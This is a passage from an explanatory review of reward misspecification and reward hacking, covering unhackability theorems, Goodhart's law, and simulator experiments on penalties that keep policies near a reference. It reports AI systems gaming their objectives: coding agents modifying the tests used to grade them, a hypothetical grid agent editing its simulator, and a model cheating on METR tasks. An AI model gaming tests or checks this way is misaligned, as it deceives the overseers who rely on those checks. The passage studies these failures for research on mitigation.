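The theorem requires the set of policies to contain an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. If it does, any two reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other, and that each distinguish at least some policies in the set, must rank all the policies in the set in the same order. An unhackable proxy therefore either gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless, or reproduces the true ranking.

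This is because a policy's value is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Moving 10% of the robot's time away from B, half to A and half to C, raises the true value by 0.15 and lowers the proxy value by 0.05, however the robot spends the rest of its time. Whenever two rewards rank policies differently, some shift of this kind raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and any open set of policies contains two that differ by a small version of that shift.

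Ruling out bad policies doesn't help, because the set of policies that score within some small distance of the best still contains an open set. Considering only policies that take one action with at least 99% probability in every state doesn't help either, for the same reason.

A finite list of policies is different. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or ignores each of three rooms, so it has eight policies. If every room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable on this list. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. As a rough rule, leaving details out is safe if the omitted details together matter less than any single detail the designer keeps.

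Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. One way to find such a proxy is to gradually change the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. The two policies must tie before their order reverses. At the first such tie, the reward gives equal value to policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

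*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. Along a line, a linear reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so it matches the true ranking, reverses it or ranks all the policies equally. The paper also applies the definition of hackability to two simulators instead of two rewards, and finds that disagreement is again almost unavoidable on large sets of policies.

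A hackable pair does not always lead to hacking. Suppose the cleaning robot may randomise, each room has a true value of 1, and the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.5 for the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 1, while cleaning only the attic 60% of the time has an expected value of 0.6 on both. The pair is hackable because switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy but lowers the true value. But cleaning the whole house maximises both rewards, so a perfect optimiser of this proxy would do exactly what the owner wants.

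The definition is also symmetric, so behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return makes a pair hackable too. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and its proxy would not reward it, but an optimiser is unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking, but they still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which doesn't cover how much true return is at stake or which policies an algorithm will reach.

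### Four ways a good proxy goes bad

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, which became known as *Goodhart's law*. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise.

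In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus error, so choosing the option with the highest proxy value also selects for error, as it did with the ten equally good signal plans. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest mechanism to counter, because a designer can use Bayes' rule to shrink the estimates.

How much harm the error does depends on how often it is extreme. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves with the same spread, on average half of the winner's lead is real, however many candidates the designer compares. If the error occasionally takes enormous values, almost all of a very large lead is error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how likely these extreme values are. They distinguish a *weak* law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from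 a *strong* law, under which it does harm.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys while everyone drives normally, but the optimised cars blocked the slip roads. Suppose 90 cars on the motorway travel at 50 km/h and 10 on the slip road travel at 30, for an average of 48. If blocking the slip road stops those 10 cars and lets the other 90 travel at 60, the average rises to 54, although ten drivers never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so this failure of the proxy did not show up in their behaviour.

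Another kind of failure, *causal* Goodhart, occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. In one small grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, and its proxy is the number of tomatoes that look watered. Watering a plant normally makes it look watered, but when the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the plants look watered to it even though they stay dry.

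*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar case for language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) may learn to reward length. Optimising a language model against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody manipulates the proxy deliberately. The manipulator may be an outsider, such as a website owner who games a search ranking, or the optimised policy itself. According to the 2022 paper, its models were too weak to do this deliberately, and its results might not hold for stronger ones. In 2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* cited reports of coding agents that modified the tests used to grade them. It also gives a hypothetical example in which an agent that maintains an electricity grid's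 software has to pass regular simulation tests and edits the simulator.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Running each signal plan on more simulated mornings reduces the effect of luck on its score, but more data about ordinary driving would not reveal the blocked slip road, and a more accurate count of plants that look watered would not help the tomatoes.

### A means rewarded as an end

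A designer may also reward a step on the way to the goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy build a three-state example in which doing so leads to the worst possible result.

The courier robot waits at the depot, where its reward is 0 per step. If it is ready to leave, a parcel arrives with a probability of 1% at each step, and the robot takes it to a customer's door. The reward for being at the door is −1, because the robot is in the way. It can then stay there or hand over the parcel, which earns 100 and sends the robot back to the depot. The objective is the long-run average reward.

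A full round takes 102 steps on average, with 100 spent waiting, one at the door and one for the delivery. The average true reward is therefore $(100 - 1)/102 = 0.97$ per step. To encourage progress, the designer might give a reward of 5 for being at the door instead of −1.

| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Never leave the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver every parcel | **0.97** | 1.03 |
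| Go to a door and stay there | −1 | **5** |

The robot that maximises the proxy goes to the first door and never hands over the parcel. A delivery gives 20 times as much reward as a step at the door, but it also sends the robot back for another long wait. If parcels arrived with a probability above 1/19, the same bonus would do no harm, because the robot would get more reward by delivering.

Marklund and his co-authors define the mistake more generally as confusing a state's reward with its *value*, which includes the rewards expected to follow. Because the objective here is an average reward, value means the bias of each starting state. Relative to the depot, making the delivery is worth about 99, and being at the door is worth about 97 because a delivery comes next.

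A proxy *conflates* the two to degree $\beta$ if it ranks policies in the same way as

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V$ the value. In the courier example, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough to keep the robot at the door. The paper proves that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the robot stays there if deliveries are rewarding enough and parcels rare enough.

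This mistake can arise even if nobody writes a bonus by hand. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Someone who sees one clip end at the depot and another end at the customer's door will probably choose the door, because they expect a delivery. The standard learning method assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clip, so it assigns reward to reaching the door itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this forward-looking way between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In the courier example, the robot would stay at the door even if a delivery were worth only 1.02.

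The theorems about staying at the door cover only the three-state example. The paper predicts trouble wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding but promising state is easy to stay in. A robot that could deliver a new parcel every few steps would be much less sensitive to the same error.

### The argument from limited information

The robot at the door earns −1 per step, which is a poor result but no disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a misspecified reward tends to do far worse. The argument has these premises:

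- The reward depends only on the outcome, meaning everything that happens, and not on how the agent brought it about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent is so capable that it finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward in the real environment.
- Competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal usually ends very badly, while acting at random changes little.
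- The proxy contains only a limited amount of information about the true reward.

The mathematics also rests on the assumptions that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the set of outcomes the agent can bring about provides no information about those rewards. Even a capable agent can rarely bring about any given outcome.

Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and all the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 boxes. The environment opens one box, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward inside it. The designer doesn't know which box will open. For the agent to get a safe outcome at least half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half of the boxes.

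With no information about safety, the top-ranked outcome in a box would be safe 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information per box, so the proxy needs about 2,300 bits in total. The general bound has the same form:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2 \frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1 - V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]$$

The left side is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true reward. $V^\dagger$ is the catastrophe threshold, $q$ is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. In the example, $p$ is 1/1,000, $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, and $q$ is 0.01. If the designer supplies less information than the bound requires, average performance falls below the threshold.

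The paper then shows that a less capable agent can do well with the same kind of proxy. It models capability as *optimisation pressure*, $\lambda$. The agent starts from a set of policies that initially looked equally good and shifts probability towards those with a higher proxy reward, shifting further when $\lambda$ is larger.

Suppose that of 1,000 such policies, 500 leave the robot waiting (proxy 0, true score 50), 499 hand parcels over (proxy 1, true score 60), and one overwrites the records (proxy 2, true score 5). Each policy's probability is proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$.

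| Optimisation pressure $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true score | 54.9 | 57.1 | **58.1** | 47.4 | 6.2 |

Mild pressure moves the robot from waiting to delivering, but strong pressure leads to the one ruinous policy. The paper calls this pattern *Goldilocks' Law*. It proves that, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and pressure beats the contemporary value, as long as some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand are in fact better than others. The theorem shows only that such a combination exists, not how to find the right pressure for a proxy the designer already has.

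### How well the premises fit real systems

The abstract of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* states that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. This is plausible for the limit on information, because that limit holds whether the proxy comes from code, human ratings or written principles. The paper's other premises fit these objectives less well.

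No existing system finds the exact maximiser of its reward in the real world. Companies often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. The paper notes that such a model does not explicitly optimise anything after deployment, although it may behave as if it did. The paper does not settle when such models are safe. According to its results, an agent that optimises imperfectly may be on either side of the peak in the table. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect danger as capability grows, but no estimate of when that danger begins.

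Designers also revise their rewards. The paper acknowledges that they can usually patch a failure once they have seen it, but argues that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. This is a good argument if the first serious failure is irreversible. If failures start small, the designer can learn from them, and the agent can ask questions or infer people's wishes from what it observes. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps updating its reward in this way.

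The size of the bound is the most doubtful part. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, the bound is only 2.3 billion bits, or about 0.3 gigabytes, even when $p$ is one in a billion. An ordinary data set can exceed that. The paper gets a prohibitively large figure by assuming that a single outcome for a coding agent takes terabytes to specify and that the designer must list millions or billions of safe outcomes. But with the threshold at 0.5, each halving of $q$ adds only about half a bit per box, so safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare for one box to need a terabyte.

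They may be that rare among all possible terabyte-long records, most of which are gibberish. However, a designer can recognise and rule out whole classes of bad outcome, such as every outcome in which the power fails, instead of judging records one at a time. The assumption of independent rewards excludes this ability.

A second theorem allows for some generalisation by grouping outcomes into classes, with the same reward throughout each class and independent rewards between classes. The bound then depends on the probability $p$ of reaching a class. The paper argues that this may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems right for very specific classes, but an agent could nearly always reach a broad class such as "the grid runs as it did last year", which would make $p$ close to 1 and the bound only a few bits.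 The designer also knows that this class is fairly safe, while the theorem treats its reward as an independent draw.

The argument is therefore strongest for agents that seek outcomes unlike anything people have experienced, because there is little to generalise from. It is weaker for an agent whose reward keeps it close to familiar conditions, although such an agent may achieve less.

### If there is no single true objective

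All of these definitions compare the proxy with a true reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could write down their own preferences given enough time, so they are uncertain about $r^*$ only because they haven't done that work. *Embedded Agency*, however, lists not knowing what we want as one of the main problems in giving a system the right values. If some outcomes are incomparable, or if preferences change, designers couldn't write down a single $r^*$ even with unlimited time.

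One way to handle incomplete preferences is to keep every reward function the designer would accept. Suppose the company can't decide between two views of how much speed should count against care. Handing parcels over scores 60 on both views, while leaving them on doorsteps scores 59 on one and 62 on the other, so there is no definite answer to whether the doorstep robot has made the service worse. Overwriting the records might score 5 on one view and 8 on the other, which is a disaster on both. So an outcome can definitely be a severe failure even when the true objective is partly undefined.

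Hackability works less well as a test when the designer is undecided between rewards. Suppose the designer accepts two rewards that rank some policies differently, and the set of policies contains an open set. By the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, a nonconstant proxy that is unhackable against both rewards would have to reproduce both rankings, which is impossible. Every nonconstant proxy is therefore hackable against at least one of them. This result follows from the designer's indecision and doesn't measure the proxy's quality.

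When preferences change, we have to decide whether to judge a policy by the earlier or the later ones. The engineer who gives up on the lowest mean wait after seeing the delays on the side road has learned something, so it makes sense to judge the signal plan by the later view. The case is different if the optimised policy caused the change. Suppose a robot keeps leaving parcels at the street corner until customers forget there was an alternative and raise their rating from 55 to 60. Judged by the new ratings, the robot is as good as one that hands parcels over. A company that scores its robots by customers' ratings at the end of the year rewards them for lowering expectations, so it needs to set the standard before the robot can influence it, or at least ask some customers whom the robot has never served.

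## What happened when proxies were optimised in simulators

A company that fixes its standard in advance can test a proxy against it in a simulator. Researchers study proxies the same way. They define a proxy and a true reward, train a policy on the proxy, and score the trained policy by the true reward.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic set of such tests in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to find out what happens to the true reward as the optimiser gets more capable.

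### Nine proxies in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the policy sets the acceleration of the rest. In one layout, cars join a motorway from a slip road. In another, 10 to 20 human-driven cars and one to four controlled ones pass through a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one. The pandemic simulator models COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and then raises, lowers or keeps the current level of restrictions, out of five possible levels.

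The glucose simulator models a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the policy decides how much insulin to give, using the last four hours of readings and doses. The last simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

Pan and colleagues built nine proxies with three kinds of error. A proxy with the wrong weights measures the right things but gives one of them too much or too little importance. One with the wrong concept measures something different, such as speed instead of journey time. One with the wrong scope measures only part of the system, as when a city monitors only its main roads and pushes congestion into side streets.

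| Simulator and true reward | Proxy | Error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, little acceleration | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No |
| | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| | Average speed instead of commute time | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic: health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health | Weights | No |
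| | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid: points, with smooth movement | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No |
| | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Glucose: cost of treatment | Health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

For each pair, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. Larger networks usually earned more proxy reward. In five pairs they also earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain size, along with a change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

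Wrong weights did harm in one of four pairs, and wrong concepts did harm in three of four. This fits the idea that leaving out a goal is worse than underweighting it, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be due to chance.

The results also depend on what "more capable" means. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues tested a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly. Larger networks did no harm, but longer training raised both the proxy and true rewards at first and then lowered the true one. In traffic, letting the policy set acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward roughly constant and reduced the true reward.

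The penalty for shooting in Riverraid shows how a strange proxy can turn out harmless. It rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, which sounds like a poor way to score points. Larger networks steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their game scores rose. (Some policies instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which is a fault in the simulator.)

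### The car that never merges

With average speed as the proxy, the smaller networks merged the car onto the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the slip road, as in the earlier example, and left its passengers stuck. The change may have been so sudden because a car cannot partly merge.

An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compare a new policy with a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best. They measure how far the two policies' choices differ across a series of situations and treat a large difference as suspicious.

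For the average-speed proxy, the test set had 23 policies, and one of the researchers had labelled 7 of them problematic. The trusted policy was a tiny network with one layer of four units. The researchers scored each detector by how often it would rate a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%.

A detector that averaged the differences over a run scored 55.4% on this set and 88.9% on policies trained for the bottleneck. One that used the range of the differences scored 71.4% and 74.1% respectively. Every detector tested scored below 60% on at least one of the five sets. A designer would need to know which detector suits the problem, which is hard before seeing the failure.

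### Who pays for the insulin

In the glucose simulator, the proxy was a medical measure of risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32. At those prices, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units ($1350/0.32 \approx 4219$). The larger networks prevented too few visits to offset the extra insulin, so their treatment cost more overall.

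Calling this a failure is odd because the patient was safer. A patient with good insurance would probably choose the larger network. The pandemic result is similar. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Its true reward fell because the public might resent strict rules while few people are visibly ill. A designer who cared only about health and the economy would have preferred the larger network.

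Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same glucose simulator with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward, roughly the reverse of the earlier setup. The policy trained on cost alone ended with a health penalty about eight times that of an ordinary insulin controller. So cost was a bad proxy for health, far worse even than health risk had been for cost. Whether a result counts as a proxy failure depends on which of the two the researchers named as the true objective.

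### Staying close to a reference policy

A proxy can fail in this way even when it correlates positively with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. Average speed was the exception, with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues, however, found that average speed correlates positively with short commutes. A proxy's correlation depends on how the cars are driven, and the two teams studied different driving. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs of their own trained networks, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared single steps of human-like driving.

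This is the reason to keep an optimised policy close to a reference policy under which the correlation is known to hold. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings.

| Setting | Proxy | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Short average commute | Imitates a model of human drivers |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Political cost included | Imitates hand-written rules and real governments' strategies |
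| Glucose | Cost | Health risk | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
| Language model | Score from a small reward model | Score from a much larger one | Trained on example answers |
| Tomato grid | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | Trained on the true reward, then given 10% random actions |

Their method subtracts a penalty from the proxy return:

$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

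The symbols mean the same as in the earlier guarantee, so $\chi^2$ is the distance from the reference policy's behaviour. A weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty, so the weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.44 standard deviations of the proxy at a correlation of 0.9 to 0.95 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.3.

A penalty on the distance between two policies can compare their actions, meaning what each would do in the same state, or their visits, meaning how often each reaches a state and takes each action there. Suppose a robot walks 100 steps beside a canal. At each step the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of falling in, and the new policy has a 2% chance. Their actions are nearly the same at every step, but the reference policy ends up in the canal on about 10% of walks and the new one on about 87%. Only the penalty on visits takes account of the time spent in the canal.

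The same thing happened with insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each decision took similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement.

Visits are harder to measure, because there is no formula for how often a neural network will reach each state. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates how many times more often the new policy reaches a given state and takes a given action there, and the algorithm uses that estimate to calculate a deduction from the reward.

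The next table gives the true return in the four simulators, as the median of five training runs.

| Simulator | Reference | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | **−1.15** | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | **−11.17** | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | **−47.6** | −43.4 |
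| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | **9.17** | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference. The penalty on visits beat the penalty on actions in all four simulators, and the penalty on actions brought no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulators. The penalty on visits closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and one trained on the true reward in the glucose simulator, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. In the tomato grid it did better than training on the true reward, so the last column is not an upper limit. The training algorithm evidently didn't find the best policy there even with the true reward.

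Laidlaw and colleagues also tried basing the penalty only on the states visited, not the actions taken in them. This did better in the pandemic simulator (−10.68) but much worse in traffic (−2.18, barely above the reference). Another version of the state-only penalty had a median of −1.34 in traffic, but its standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6, which suggests that at least one run went very badly.

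That other version measures distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the usual choice for language models. It penalises rare behaviour much less than $\chi^2$ does. For the earlier courier robot that always takes the shortcut, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the KL divergence is $\ln 100 = 4.6$. If the human couriers took the shortcut 0.01% of the time instead of 1%, $\chi^2$ would be 9,999 and the KL divergence would be 9.2.

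The distinction between actions and visits mostly disappears for a language model that writes one answer at a time, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. The true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 with no penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best $\chi^2$ penalty. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.27 and 0.07, so the difference between the two penalties is a weak reason to prefer $\chi^2$.

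A more serious problem with all these results is that the published figure for each type of penalty comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true return. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) try to do without that knowledge. They train a policy to maximise its worst-case performance across all rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy under the reference policy.

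Their formula is easier to follow if we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The true reward is then $\rho$ times the proxy, plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, the remainder is as low as possible on whatever the new policy does more often. If the policy's proxy gain is $g$, the lowest possible change in true return is

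$$\rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Suppose a policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy and has $\chi^2 = 4$. With a correlation of 0.9, it improves the true return by at least 0.145 standard deviations, compared with 0.142 under the earlier guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.3, the worst case is a loss of 1.35, while the earlier formula allows a loss of 3.03. The new formula is therefore most useful for weak proxies, where the old one was too pessimistic.

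Liu and colleagues reran the penalty on visits alongside their own method. In the table, "worst case" is the change from the reference policy in standard deviations, leaving out behaviour that the reference policy never shows. (Nothing limits how bad the true reward could be there.)

| Setting | True return, reference | True return, penalty | True return, robust | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, robust |
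|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | **−666** | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | **−11.01** | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | **−48.2** | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | **9.10** | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | **16.51** | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The robust method always has a better worst case than the simpler penalty, often by a huge factor, partly because it trains for that measure. But it does worse on the true reward the researchers had in mind in three of the five settings. The trade-off may be worth making, since a designer who doesn't know the true reward may care more about the worst case than about one particular reward.

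However, every robust policy in the table has a negative worst case, while the reference policy's is zero by construction. By the method's own standard, the company would have done better to keep its existing policy. The training therefore didn't find the maximum of its objective. One likely reason is the network that estimates visits. Liu and colleagues found that training this network more thoroughly improved the older method's worst case too, and they doubt that the network detects rare behaviour reliably.

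The results also depend heavily on the assumed correlation, and either method can produce the failure it is meant to prevent if the designer picks the wrong setting. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each of the four simulators. The robust policy had a lower true return than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 settings, and in traffic it beat the reference only at 0.3 and 0.4. The penalty method, with its strength computed from the same nine values, fell below the reference in 21 of 36, including all nine in the tomato grid. However, Liu and colleagues note that these values cover only a narrow range of strengths.

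They chose the value with the best worst-case return, which at least doesn't require the true reward. They also suggest scoring a sample of the reference policy's steps by the true reward and estimating the correlation from those scores. A small sample would give an imprecise estimate. With 30 independent steps and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73.

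A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out many far-fetched rewards. In traffic, the policy's worst case over such sums was a gain of 0.20 standard deviations. When the true reward could also depend on commute time, which was not among the training features, the worst case became a loss of 0.12. An improvement is therefore guaranteed only if the designer has listed the right features, and average speed was a bad proxy because it omitted one.

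### Learned rewards and disputed scores

Learned rewards fail in ways similar to the hand-written formulas described so far. In a 2018 experiment described by Pan and colleagues, Borja Ibarz and others trained a network to predict reward in Atari games including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, froze it, and kept optimising the player against it. Eventually the predicted score was high but the actual score was low. In an earlier experiment with a learned reward, a player of the table-tennis game Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

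The proxy scores alone may not reveal the problem. In a cleaning gridworld from October 2026, a policy that exploited the proxy scored 24.0 on it and 0 on the true reward, while one that did not exploit it scored 23.9 and 3.6. An optimiser using only the proxy would choose the first policy, gaining 0.1 (about 0.4%) on the proxy and losing all of the true reward. A slightly less thorough search might well have stopped at the second policy, and its designer would have thought the proxy was fine.

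The scores researchers use to judge finished systems can have the same weakness. METR, which tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

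The model's behaviour was the same under each count, but the choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. The estimate is higher when cheated tasks count as successes than when they count as failures. Someone who wants to know what the model can be trusted to do would count cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. METR had warned a month earlier that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures shouldn't be read as precise.

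### How often proxies fail

These experiments show that an optimiser can raise a plausible proxy while lowering the true reward, that more capability can make this worse, and that the change can come suddenly. They provide much less evidence about how common such failures are, because Pan and colleagues set out to build misspecified rewards, and Laidlaw and colleagues write that they adjusted their training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but the number of failures can't be used to estimate how often they happen elsewhere.

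The samples are also small. Even if the nine pairs were a random selection of real proxies, five failures would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere between about 21% and 86%. Most of the later comparisons rest on five training runs per method, in variants of the same few simulators. Results can also change a lot between teams. In the pandemic experiments, the penalty on visits improved on the reference policy originally, but did worse than it when Liu and colleagues ran it.

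The "true" reward in each simulator is also a formula, and a policy that does well on it might still disappoint the people it affects. This is clearest in the language-model experiment, which measures how far one proxy departs from a better one. Its true reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on that model for comparison because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

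To find out how often proxies fail in ordinary use, researchers would have to choose projects without knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every reward that a sample of companies trained on in a given year. Before training began, the people affected would decide how to judge the finished policy, and they would judge the policy it was meant to replace in the same way. The engineers would then train as they normally do. The researchers would count the new policies that turned out worse than the old ones, including any that were never deployed, and measure how much worse they were. If about one project in ten failed, it would take roughly 380 projects to estimate that rate to within three percentage points.

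## How rewards are designed and checked

Engineers usually write a reward in several drafts. Some changes between drafts don't affect which policy is best, so engineers can make them freely, for example to help an algorithm learn faster.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the ranking of policies the same, but adding a constant to every reward can change it. For the ranking to stay the same when a constant is added, all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length, according to Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If every run lasts 100 steps, an extra 2 per step adds 200 to every return. If runs never end and the discount factor is 0.9, it adds $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ to every return.

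When runs can end early, adding a constant to the reward for each step may change the best policy. In the earlier example, adding 2 to a reward of −1 per step made a four-step run rank above a two-step one. A robot with that reward would delay reaching its goal for as long as possible.

Engineers often want to add something more informative than a constant. A courier robot rewarded only for deliveries may wander for a long time before making one, so its designer might add a bonus for moving towards the customer. Adding hints like this is called *reward shaping*.

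In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned the reward on part of every lap and lost nothing on the rest.

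In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might be higher closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

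$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials between the first and last states cancel. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the run goes on. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends on where the run starts and not on what the robot does. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

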